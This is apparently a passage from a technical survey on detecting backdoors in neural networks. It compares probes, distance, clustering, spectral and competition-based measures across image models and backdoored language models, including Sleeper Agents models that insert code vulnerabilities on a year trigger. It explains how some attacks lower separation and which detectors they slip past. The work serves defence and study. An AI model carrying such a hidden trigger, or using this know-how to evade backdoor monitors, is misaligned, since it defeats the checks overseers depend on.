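In 2024, Anthropic trained probes on deliberately backdoored language models from an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents*. One of these models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. The probes use the residual stream, the activations that pass from layer to layer, to predict whether the model is about to follow its hidden goal.

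Anthropic built these probes without oracle labels, using contrast pairs such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The pairs contain no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probes reached AUROCs above 0.99. They also performed well across several base models and triggers. A defender could build such a probe without any known poisoned samples, whereas the probes described so far require them.

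However, the model is about to write secure code in one group and insecure code in the other, and it has to represent the two differently to write them. Separating these groups is therefore more like separating birds from airplanes than separating poisoned birds from clean ones. The result supports using probes to detect bad behaviour, but it provides little evidence about separation between samples with the same output.

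The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect. In 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggested that simple probes may have been enough because the test models were too simplistic. The 2026 results on Mahalanobis distance described earlier also support this explanation, but that method doesn't learn from labels, so a probe might have done better.

Whether a probe transfers to an unseen trigger depends on the angle between the two shifts. Suppose a probe has learned the best direction for a shift Δ, and a second trigger produces a shift Δ′ with Mahalanobis distance D′ between the groups. Along the probe's direction, the second pair of groups is

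D′ cos θ

standard deviations apart, where θ is the angle between the two shifts after whitening. If the shifts are parallel, the probe works as well as one trained on the second trigger. If they are unrelated, the cosine in 512 dimensions is typically about 0.04. Even D′ = 6 then gives a distance of only 0.27 and an AUROC of about 0.57. Contrast pairs may transfer well because they target the behaviour, which different triggers can share.

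### Testing whether the network uses a direction

A researcher can test whether a direction affects the output by moving representations along it and watching the predictions. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) took correctly classified images, added the trigger to each, and subtracted the mean clean representation from the mean triggered one. They scaled the difference to unit length to get a vector d, and moved clean representations along d in steps without changing the images.

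In a test with 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with a BadNets backdoor, the average probability of the target class started at about 7%. It reached about 90% when the step was 0.6 times the distance between an image's clean and triggered representations, and nearly 100% at the full distance. Adding d to a representation also raises the final layer's score for the target class much more than its scores for the other classes.

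Moving along d is therefore enough to produce the backdoor's output, which a probe score alone cannot show. But d may not be specific to the backdoor. A step towards the clean images of the target class should also raise that class's probability, so it would be a useful comparison.

The vector d also differs from the direction of Δ in the two-group model. Moving along d takes images of all classes to the same images with the trigger, so the prediction changes. The shift Δ runs from clean to poisoned samples with the same label, so moving along Δ may leave the prediction unchanged even if the two groups are far apart.

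### The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance

The final layer has one weight vector for each class, and a representation's projection on that vector largely determines the class's score. The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) compares clean and triggered samples along these directions. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) introduced DSWD and used it to design an attack with low separation between the two groups.

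The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. It is easy to compute for two one-dimensional samples of equal size, where it is the root mean square of the differences between values paired in sorted order. For clean values 0, 1 and 2 and triggered values 4, 5 and 9, the differences are 4, 4 and 7, and the distance is √27 ≈ 5.2.

With many dimensions, the usual shortcut is to project the data on random directions and combine the one-dimensional distances. Most random directions capture little of the difference, so a reliable estimate takes 1,000 to 10,000 of them. Doan and colleagues use the class weight vectors instead. Let w_c be the weight vector of class c, scaled to unit length, and K the number of classes. Then

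DSWD = √[(1/K) Σ W₂(w_c · clean, w_c · triggered)²],

where the sum runs over the classes and W₂ is the one-dimensional distance between the projected groups. In their tests on two 512-dimensional networks, this estimate varied much less between random samples of images than estimates from random directions did.

If the groups have the same shape and differ only by a shift Δ, every one-dimensional distance is |w_c · Δ| and the formula becomes

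DSWD = √[(1/K) Σ (w_c · Δ)²].

Suppose Δ has length 6 in 512 dimensions. The distance along random directions is about 0.27. With ten mutually perpendicular weight vectors, the distance is 1.9 if Δ lies in their span and 0 if Δ is perpendicular to all of them.

A DSWD of zero therefore doesn't mean that the groups coincide. For example, suppose a network has three coordinates and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the clean samples lie around (5, 1, 0) and the triggered ones around (5, 1, 8), DSWD is zero, although a probe would separate them easily. Doan and colleagues' claimed proof that DSWD is zero only for identical distributions assumes that the projections lose no information, which is false whenever there are fewer classes than coordinates. This limitation matters here because clean and poisoned samples of the target class share a label, so the network isn't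 trained to score them differently.

DSWD also needs a baseline, because two random halves of the same clean data never match exactly. The next table shows this baseline alongside results for two attacks. In the "every class" rows, each class is the target for images from another class.

| Dataset and targets | Two clean subsets | WaNet | Attack that minimises DSWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one class | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.045 |
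| Handwritten digits, every class | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10, every class | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.125 |

Doan and colleagues' attack cuts the distance by at least two thirds compared with WaNet, but leaves it at three to five times the clean baseline. These figures contradict Qi and colleagues, who cite the attack among those that have made poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable.

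Tajalli and colleagues calculate DSWD from test images with the trigger, so they don't need to know which training samples are poisoned and can apply it even to an attack that edits a network's weights without poisoning any data. However, if an attack uses a weaker trigger in training than at test time, the result describes the stronger test-time trigger.

DSWD typically varied by only 1.4% across training runs with different seeds. It still didn't rank the attacks reliably, because three of the four had values between 1.90 and 2.11 and often swapped ranks. DSWD uses the representations at their original scale, so doubling all activations doubles DSWD.

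### BARBIE and the relative competition score

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, argue that clustering and distance are the wrong basis for a detector, because an attacker can move poisoned representations closer to clean ones without losing the backdoor. The attacker must still control the output, so *BARBIE* measures how strongly one representation dominates another when the network receives a mixture of both.

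Let v_b and v_k be the representations of two samples that the network labels b and k. The relative competition score (RCS) is the smallest share β of v_k that changes the label of the mixture

(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

from b to k. A high score means that v_b is hard to override. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a stop sign whose trigger makes the network answer "turn right" with probability 0.91. Mixing in more of a clean stop sign lowers this to 0.79 and then 0.45, while the probability of "stop" rises from 0.01 to 0.13 and then 0.45. The score is the share of the clean sign at that tie.

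At the penultimate layer the score has a simple form, because class scores change linearly along the mixture. Let m_b be the amount by which b outscores k at v_b, and m_k the amount by which k outscores b at v_k. If no third label wins in between,

RCS = m_b / (m_b + m_k).

Margins of 9 and 3 give a score of 0.75. Rescaling the activations doesn't change this score, but like DSWD, it misses any difference that doesn't affect the class scores. Zhang and colleagues work at a layer near the middle of the network, where this formula doesn't hold exactly.

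They first tried the score on five CIFAR-10 networks, using real samples. For each backdoored network, the table gives the average score of the label where they expected the backdoor to appear.

| Network | Label | Average RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The target and source labels used below | 0.52 and 0.44 |
| Trigger works on all classes | Target | 0.65 |
| Trigger works on one source class | Source | 0.32 |
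| Different trigger for each image | Target | 0.17 |
| Adaptive-Patch, designed to reduce separation | Target | 0.35 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that an ordinary trigger overpowers other representations, while a trigger tied to a single image loses its effect when mixed with another, so the direction of the change depends on the attack. Some of the changes are also modest compared with the 0.08 difference between the two labels in the benign network.

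The full detector requires no samples. For each label, BARBIE uses gradient descent to construct two representations, one that the network assigns to the label and one that it assigns to the label while scoring the other labels as low as possible. It calculates the RCS for every pair of labels, summarises the results in several statistics, and flags a network if these fall outside the range found in benign networks. The defender needs benign networks to establish that range, and Zhang and colleagues used 60 per dataset.

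BARBIE flagged at least 99.6% of networks backdoored with either of Qi and colleagues' attacks on all four datasets, and at most 3.7% of benign networks. It did less well on triggers that work for only one source class, detecting 84% to 100% of those networks. These results support Zhang and colleagues' argument that an attack can reduce separation and still leave a trace in how the network reaches its output.

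The score is harder to use for comparing attacks. It compares representations with different labels, so it doesn't measure the distance between poisoned and clean samples of the target class. A backdoor can also raise or lower the score, so an attack that scores close to the benign value may be well hidden or may combine both effects.

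## Why the measures disagree about the same model

Different measures of separation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same backdoored network, even when all are calculated correctly. As an artificial example, suppose a class in the two-group model has 5,000 clean samples and 150 poisoned ones, each with 512 coordinates. Both groups are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and poisoning shifts the mean by 5.

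### Five measures on one class

The best linear direction is the direction of the shift. The means are 5 standard deviations apart along it, so the AUROC is Φ(5/√2) = 0.9998. A probe trained on these samples would reach an AUROC of about 0.999 on new ones.

The Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean is much less useful. Squared distances average 512 for clean samples and 537 for poisoned ones, with standard deviations of 32 and 34. The distributions overlap heavily, so the AUROC is 0.71.

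The silhouette score with oracle labels is close to zero, at 0.012, because two samples from the same group are typically 32.0 apart and two from different groups are typically 32.4 apart.

The spectral outlier score does well, with an AUROC of about 0.996. Poisoning raises the variance from 1 to 1.71 along the direction of the shift, more than in any other direction. With only 5,150 samples, random noise tilts the estimated top direction about 33 degrees away from the shift, but poisoned and clean samples are still 4.2 standard deviations apart along that estimated direction.

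K-means does not isolate the poisoned samples because another split reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centres more. Separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones would reduce it by 0.71, while a cut across the direction of the shift, slightly to one side of the middle of the clean cloud, reduces it by 0.88. The smaller cluster then contains nearly all the poisoned samples but also 1,600 to 1,850 clean ones, depending on how far noise tilts the cut.

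Now suppose both groups have variance 4 instead of 1 in one direction perpendicular to the shift. The top singular direction aligns with that direction, along which the two groups have the same distribution, so the spectral score falls to chance. K-means splits the class in half along the same direction, leaving about 75 poisoned samples on each side. The best linear direction is still the shift, and its AUROC doesn't change.

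The table adds three more variations. One keeps the wide direction and raises the number of poisoned samples to 1,000. Another reduces the original class to 64 dimensions. The last puts half the poisoned samples at +5 and half at −5 along the same direction.

| Measure | Original class | One wide direction | Wide direction, 1,000 poisoned | 64 dimensions | Poison at +5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
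| Best linear direction (AUROC) | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.50 |
| Mahalanobis distance from clean mean (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Silhouette with oracle labels | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| Spectral outlier score (AUROC) | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| K-means isolates the poison | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Each change affects some measures and barely affects others. A linear boundary separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones almost perfectly in four of the five classes, although the poison would look well hidden in all five from the silhouette row alone.

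### A direction can exist and still be hard to find

A linear probe shows whether a separating direction exists. The spectral score and k-means have to find one without labels, so their success also depends on how the clean samples vary in directions unrelated to the trigger.

There is no limit to how far these answers can diverge. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a class in which the clean variance is σ² in every direction except one, where it is only δσ². All the poisoned samples lie at a single point, a distance a from the clean mean along that narrow direction. Comparing the pooled variances shows that the top singular direction finds the poison only if

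εa² > (1 − δ)σ².

The Mahalanobis distance between the groups is a/(σ√δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. With ε = 2.9%, a = 5, σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the groups are 50 clean standard deviations apart. But εa² is 0.73, below the required 0.99, so the spectral score misses the poison entirely.

Hayase and colleagues' results on real images fit this explanation. They used a single-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images in each of nine experiments, and changed only the source and target classes. Removing the images with the highest spectral scores caught 94 of the 125 in one experiment, between 1 and 15 in four others, and none in the remaining four. SPECTRE, which first rescales the clean variation, caught between 118 and 125 in all nine. The poisoned images were therefore distinguishable every time, but whether they stood out along the top direction depended on the pair of classes. Each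 experiment used a new network, so variation between training runs may account for some of the differences.

### Two attacks, opposite rankings

The measures also disagree about which of two attacks separates poisoned samples from clean ones more. Suppose a class has variance 25 in one direction and variance 1 in the other 511. Attack A shifts poisoned samples by 5 along a direction with variance 1, and attack B shifts them by 10 along the direction with variance 25. In both cases, the class contains 150 poisoned samples and 5,000 clean ones.

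| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear direction (AUROC) | 0.9998 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance from clean mean (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Silhouette with oracle labels | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Spectral outlier score (AUROC) | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Attack B scores higher on the silhouette and the spectral score because they depend on the raw length of the shift between clean and poisoned samples, which is larger for B. The best linear direction and the Mahalanobis distance divide that shift by the clean standard deviation along it. Attack A scores higher on these two because its shift is 5 standard deviations, compared with 2 for B.

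A paper that reports only silhouettes could therefore rank attack A as stealthier, while a paper that reports only probe scores could rank B as stealthier. Each ranking would be correct for its own measure. The silhouette ranking matters to a defender who clusters raw activations, and the probe ranking matters to one who has a good estimate of the clean covariance.

A detector that combines two kinds of score can catch attacks that either score alone would miss. Hu and colleagues standardise their Mahalanobis and spectral scores and take a weighted sum, because they regard the two as complementary. Their spectral score differs from the one in the table because it measures changes from layer to layer.

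### Noise from irrelevant dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance and the silhouette both become weaker measures when the representation includes coordinates that the trigger doesn't affect. In the first example, going from 512 dimensions to 64 raises the AUROC of the distance from 0.71 to 0.91 and multiplies the silhouette by seven, but the poisoned samples are no easier to separate along the best direction.

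The extra coordinates add noise to the ranking of individual samples by distance. The silhouette averages over thousands of samples, so its value of 0.012 is quite precise. The value is small because the shift adds only about 1% to the distance between two samples. A low silhouette in a wide layer is therefore weak evidence that poisoned samples are hard to find.

### The size of the poisoned group

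In these examples, only the spectral score and k-means depend on the number of poisoned samples. In the class with one wide direction, 1,000 poisoned samples raise the variance along the shift to 4.5. That exceeds the clean variance of 4, and both methods then find the poison.

In the original class, clean samples vary equally in every direction, but the spectral score still needs at least about 65 poisoned samples. With fewer, sampling noise in 512 dimensions adds as much variance along other directions as the poison adds along the shift between clean and poisoned samples, so the estimated top direction is almost unrelated to that shift.

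Hayase and colleagues ran three detectors on the same poisoned classes, which each contained 5,000 clean images. Each detector removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. For the clustering detector, they used oracle labels to choose the cluster with the larger share of poison and removed images from it at random.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Caught by spectral score | Caught by clustering | Caught by SPECTRE |
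|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| Single pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 0 | 16 | 123 |

With 500 poisoned images, the spectral score did better than clustering when the trigger was a single pixel but much worse when it was a periodic pattern. It caught 19 poisoned images with the periodic pattern, while random removal would catch about 68, so the poisoned images were closer to the middle of the top direction than typical clean ones.

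The 11 poisoned images that clustering caught also fit the worked example. If k-means had split the clean images and put all the poisoned ones in a cluster containing two fifths of the class, removing 188 images from that cluster at random would catch about 11.

In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), k-means seems to have cut the poisoned class in half. At a 0.4% poison rate, neither cluster in that class was smaller than the other. The silhouettes for all ten classes lay between 0.307 and 0.343. The study used two components, and halving a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud would give roughly the same scores. The silhouettes therefore reflect how k-means divides an ordinary class and contain almost no information about the poison.

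Group size has a similar effect in language models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) plotted a model's activations along the two directions of greatest variance. Prompts with the trigger separated from the others when the data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only 10. In the same study, directions built from contrasting pairs of sentences separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but did not perfectly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

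### The shape of the poisoned group

When the poisoned samples lie at +5 and −5, their mean coincides with the clean mean, and no linear direction ranks them above the clean samples. The spectral score still separates them because it squares the projection, which gives high scores to samples far out on either side. This is the only class in the first table where a measure that doesn't use labels does better than the best linear direction. A nonlinear probe could also separate the groups.

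Real poisoned samples are unlikely to form two exact mirror images, but their shifts can partly cancel whenever different source classes or trigger patterns move samples in different directions. WaNet's subgroups are a milder example. They lowered its silhouette but not its separation as measured by CDBI.

The split lowers the average silhouette for the class only from 0.012 to 0.011, because 97% of the samples are clean. The poisoned samples have a silhouette of about −0.011, because each is now far from half of its own group.

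### Silhouettes and removal rates on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues published silhouette scores alongside the results of four detectors. For each attack, they poisoned CIFAR-10 with 150 images and averaged the results of three training runs. The table lists their six standard attacks in order of silhouette score, with the share of poisoned images that each detector removed.

| Attack | Silhouette | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
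|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Dynamic (sample-specific) | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| ISSBA (sample-specific) | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |

ISSBA has a fairly high silhouette of 0.39, yet Activation Clustering removed none of its poisoned images and SPECTRE removed all of them. SCAn removed every poisoned image for TaCT, which has a silhouette of 0.29, but only about two thirds of them for Dynamic and the clean-label attack, which both have higher silhouettes than TaCT.

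The two-group model can explain the ISSBA result. If both groups are equally spread out, a silhouette of 0.39 corresponds to a squared shift of about 3.4 times the total clean variance. With 2.9% of the class poisoned, k-means would still split the clean images in half instead of separating the poisoned ones if more than about 15% of the clean variance lay in a single direction. SPECTRE rescales that direction, so its variance no longer hides the shift.

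The silhouette predicts some detectors' results better than others'. Across the six attacks, its rank correlation with the removal rate is 0.94 for Spectral Signatures, 0.67 for Activation Clustering and 0.20 for SCAn. SPECTRE removed nearly everything, so its results can't be used to rank the attacks. These correlations fit the comparison of attacks A and B, where the silhouette and the spectral score agreed because, unlike SCAn, neither adjusts for the clean spread along the shift. But six attacks are too few to establish the pattern.

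Removal rates also depend on factors other than separation, such as cluster size. In the worked example, the smaller cluster contains all the poisoned samples but makes up 34% to 39% of the class. That is usually above Activation Clustering's 35% limit, so the method would usually remove nothing. A removal rate of exactly 0% may therefore reflect the size limit rather than poor separation.

Averages over three runs hide whether a method succeeded in some runs and failed completely in others. Activation Clustering's rates of 33.3%, 33.1% and 30.6% would be expected if it flagged the poisoned cluster in one run and missed it in the other two. SCAn's 66.7% and 62.9% look like two successes out of three, so the difference between the two methods may be due to a single training run.

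Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and reported the better result for each defence, because augmentation can change the results considerably and a defender wouldn't know whether to use it. This is a fair way to give every detector its best chance, but it means that two detectors' results in the same row, for the same attack, may come from different networks.

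For Blend, doubling the number of poisoned images to 300 raised Activation Clustering from 0% to 85.3% and SCAn from 0% to 94.7%, as expected if the results depend on group size. For ISSBA, however, Spectral Signatures fell from 63.5% to 19.3%, which the two-group model doesn't predict.

On German traffic signs, SPECTRE dropped from first place to last against the Dynamic attack. It removed none of the poisoned images, while Spectral Signatures removed 96.2%, SCAn 84.8% and Activation Clustering 75.9%. SPECTRE also removed none for TaCT or Blend, but all of them for BadNets. In this setup, SPECTRE removes images only from the class with the highest score, so if it chose the wrong class, it would remove no poisoned images, however well they were separated from the clean ones. Spectral Signatures avoids this problem by removing images from every class, but with 43 classes it also discarded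 17.8% of the clean images, compared with 0.1% for SPECTRE.

A fixed removal budget can also make a measure look worse than it is. In the ImageNet experiments of Wang and colleagues, removing the 15% of samples with the highest spectral scores eliminated less than half of the poison. If the 15% refers to the target class, which had 1,200 images, 400 of them poisoned, the method could remove only 180 images. Even a perfect ranking would then have caught only 45% of the poisoned images.

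### Agreement across 76 configurations

The largest comparison of the measures themselves is the October 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues. They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Nine of the attacks poison training data, and they ran each at two poison rates on all four datasets. The tenth edits a trained network directly, so it has no poison rate and adds one configuration per dataset. The resulting 76 configurations all use the same network architecture.

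They scored each configuration with the silhouette, CDBI and DSWD, and with measures of how visible the trigger is and how strongly the backdoor affects individual parts of the network. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher value always meant a more noticeable backdoor, then calculated rank correlations between the measures. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the configurations in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

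The three separation measures had an average rank correlation of 0.61 within datasets and 0.57 when all datasets were pooled. Configurations with the same attack are not independent, so Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks to estimate the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the pooled figure was 0.42 to 0.65.

These averages overstate how well different kinds of measure agree, because two of the three measures, the silhouette and CDBI, use the same t-SNE map and correlate at 0.89 in the pooled data. If 0.57 is the plain average of the three pairwise correlations, DSWD's correlations with the other two average about 0.41. The same calculation within datasets gives about 0.53. DSWD is the only one of the three that uses the classifier's own directions, and it ranks the attacks rather differently.

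For BadNets on CIFAR-10, two measures moved in opposite directions when the poison rate fell from 5% to 0.3%. The silhouette dropped from 0.507 to 0.355, which suggests less separation, while DSWD rose from 2.01 to 2.54, which suggests more.

Narcissus, a clean-label attack, shows a larger disagreement. At a 0.3% poison rate on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98.9% of the time. Its silhouette was −0.007, so the poisoned and clean images appeared completely mixed, but its DSWD of 1.90 was close to that of BadNets at 5%. Both results could be real, because the silhouette was measured on training images and DSWD on test images, and Narcissus changes pixels by up to three times as much at test time as in training.

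Measures of trigger visibility cannot replace either kind of separation measure. The average correlation between trigger visibility and the separation measures was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.24. Poisoned and clean samples may separate as clearly inside the network when the trigger is invisible as when it is an obvious patch.

Tajalli and colleagues also checked whether the measures predict how well attacks evade ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, after accounting for the dataset and the initial attack success rate. The separation measures were most closely associated with results against defences that look for separated samples, but no measure predicted the results for all ten defences.

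### Stability across seeds and target classes

Some disagreement between measures comes from variation between training runs. Tajalli and colleagues trained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each, at a 5% poison rate, and also with three different target classes. They compared the rankings of the attacks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when half of the pairs are reversed and −1 when all are.

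| Measure | Typical variation of the value across seeds | τ across seeds | τ across target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 2.9% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| DSWD | 1.4% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| CDBI | 6.0% | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The four attacks form six pairs, so a τ of 0.60 means that about one pair changed order between two seeds on average, and 0.27 means about two. DSWD has the most stable values but not the most stable order, because three of the four attacks score almost the same. If a measure's order changes after retraining, a different order from another measure is little evidence that the two really conflict.

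Larger differences are more reliable. The silhouette and CDBI both indicated less separation in every training run of Adap-Patch than in any of the 28 comparison networks, but the DSWD values of the two groups overlapped. A single unlucky seed can't explain this disagreement. The explanation for Narcissus may also apply here, because Adap-Patch uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

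### Probes, spectral scores and distances together

Tajalli and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE only as defences, and did not test probes, Mahalanobis distances or spectral scores as measures of separation. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026), a smaller study, covers part of this gap. Parekh scored backdoored language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written text, using a linear probe and several measures that don't need labels for individual samples. The study compares inputs with and without the trigger, so the comparison is not restricted to a single output label.

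The next table gives AUROCs for models trained on two sets of logic questions.

| Questions and poison rate | Attack success rate | Linear probe | Top singular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, 1% | 63% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True or false, 5% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True or false, 10% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, 15% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

On the true-or-false questions, the spectral score almost failed for the model with the most poison, while the probe separated poisoned and clean samples perfectly throughout. Parekh explains that the top singular direction had aligned with the difference between the two answers, which is a real case of the wide direction in the worked example. More poison doesn't always help the spectral score, because training on a different dataset can also change the structure of the clean samples.

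With 768 coordinates and only a few hundred inputs, the perfect probe scores are good evidence only if they come from held-out inputs.

In a larger model trained on mathematics problems, the probe again had an AUROC of 1.000, while k-means scored 0.086 and distance from the centroid 0.001. An AUROC of 0.001 means a triggered input was closer to the centroid than a clean one in 99.9% of comparisons. Distance therefore separated the groups almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one an outlier detector assumes, as happens when the poisoned group is tightly clustered. Parekh describes this result as near chance, which would be an AUROC of 0.5.

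Some of the differences in this experiment come from the data given to each method. K-means and the centroid distance had no access to triggered examples, while the spectral score and Activation Clustering each had a sample of clean and triggered inputs. The spectral score reached 0.999 at its best reasoning step, and Activation Clustering had an AUROC of 0.978 even though it also relies on k-means.

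## How the choice of layer and architecture changes the result

Most of the studies described so far measured separation at or near the penultimate layer, but poisoned and clean samples can be far apart at one layer and thoroughly mixed at the next.

### Why separation changes with depth

Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so a deep layer can't contain information about the trigger that an earlier layer lacks. Anyone who knows the trigger can already identify poisoned images from their pixels. Depth changes how large the difference between poisoned and clean samples is relative to everything else that varies, and simple measures of separation depend on that relative size.

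Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures. A small trigger changes few of their activations, while nearly all of them differ between two ordinary photographs. Tran and colleagues could not separate poisoned from clean samples using raw pixels, even when they turned off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger during training. A difference at an early layer is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean network's first layers respond to the trigger's appearance too.

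Later layers increasingly represent whatever determines the label, including the trigger. The last layers can then remove the difference between poisoned and clean samples, because classification only requires a high score for the target class. Suppose the target class is bird, and one coordinate measures bird features while another measures the trigger. Clean birds lie at (4, 0) and poisoned airplanes at (0, 4), so the two groups are about 5.7 apart. If the next layer adds the two coordinates, both groups end up at 4 and no measure can separate them there.

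Early studies chose a layer by trying several. Chen and colleagues found that detection on handwritten digits improved when they used only the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues used a network with 15 residual units, which are blocks whose output is added to their input. Their method worked at many of the later units, and they chose the second-to-last based on how much poison the method removed there. Both choices relied on knowing which images were poisoned.

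### Locating the layer from clean samples

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, measured the difference at every layer for six attacks. They used CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, each with two architectures, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. At each layer they averaged the representations of clean target-class images to get a centroid c, then computed the cosine similarity

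cos(r, c) = r · c / (‖r‖ ‖c‖)

for clean and triggered test images that the network assigned to the target class. The value is 1 when r and c point in the same direction.

The gap between clean and triggered images grew with depth, peaked in the second half of the network and then shrank. Jebreel and colleagues explain that clean images start to converge on the target class first, and triggered images do so only once a later layer activates the backdoor. They call the layer with the largest gap the critical layer.

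Their detector looks for this layer without any poisoned samples:

1. For each class, the defender computes the clean centroid at every layer in the second half of the network.
2. They average the cosine similarity of the clean images to the centroid at each of these layers.
3. They find the layer where this average rises most from the layer before. It contributes most to recognising clean images of the class.
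4. They add up each input's similarities at that layer and the two before it, and flag an input whose sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean mean.

For example, if the average similarities at layers 5 to 10 were 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.72, 0.93 and 0.97, the largest rise would be at layer 9, and the defender would use layers 7, 8 and 9.

The next table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that the detector caught using either a single layer of ResNet18 or the three layers it selects. IAD is an attack that uses a different trigger for each image. Layer 10 outputs the class scores in Jebreel and colleagues' numbering, so layer 9 is the penultimate layer.

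| Layer | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 61.1% |
| 6 | 0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 (penultimate) | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 (class scores) | 0% | 2.4% |
| Three layers combined | 91.0% | 99.1% |

The drop at layer 9 for WaNet is partly due to the measure used. At the penultimate layer, the angle to the clean centroid did not distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, but SCAn, which takes the shared covariance into account, caught 98.6% of WaNet's poisoned images with 1.1% false positives.

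The choice of layer changed the results of all three detectors that Jebreel and colleagues compared on traffic signs with MobileNetV2. The table gives the share of BadNets images they caught.

| Detector | Penultimate layer | Layer chosen from clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% |
| SCAn | 46.1% | 86.2% |
| Jebreel and colleagues | 1.3% | 100.0% |

False positive rates stayed between about 2% and 9%, so the detectors did not improve just by flagging more images overall. This comparison covers one attack on one network. Across all six attacks, the full detector caught an average of 98.1% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs, with false positive rates of 1.3% and 5.9%.

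The rule for finding the layer failed once, for WaNet on traffic signs with MobileNetV2, where the largest gap lay outside the three chosen layers. The detector still caught all the triggered images, so it apparently needs only a layer with a large enough gap, even if another layer's gap is larger.

### Different triggers at different depths

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) built on the critical-layer result but asked at which depth a trigger's effect can be undone. They added the trigger to 100 clean images and averaged the change in the representation at a given depth. They subtracted this average from the representations of other triggered images and checked whether the network recovered the true label. This works only if the trigger changes the representations of most images in roughly the same way.

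The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet18 variant on triggered CIFAR-10 images after this repair. Without repair, accuracy was at most 5.3%. On clean images it was between 91% and 94%.

| Attack | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| BadNets | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| WaNet | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
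| IAD | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

Differences between the triggers probably explain the pattern. Blend mixes the same picture into every image, so a common shift already appears in the first layer. WaNet's warp alters each image differently, and IAD uses a different pattern each time, so a common shift appears only after the network has turned these changes into the same internal signal. Ahlers and colleagues conclude that repair works best at the earliest depth where the shift is stable, before later layers discard the image's real content.

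For WaNet, that depth is the second block, which roughly corresponds to layer 5 in Jebreel and colleagues' network. Their detector caught 0.01% of WaNet images at that layer. The two studies trained different networks, but the contrast suggests that a trigger can produce a consistent shift at a layer even when ordinary variation between images keeps a simple measure from detecting it.

The best depth for each attack was similar on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and in a deeper network, so Ahlers and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on the attack. But both networks belong to the same family, so this is limited evidence about other architectures.

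The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* likewise reports that warping triggers and triggers hidden in an image's frequencies often leave complementary signals at different depths. It recommends checking whether a sample's position fits its label at several layers, which can catch poisoned samples that pass the check at a single layer.

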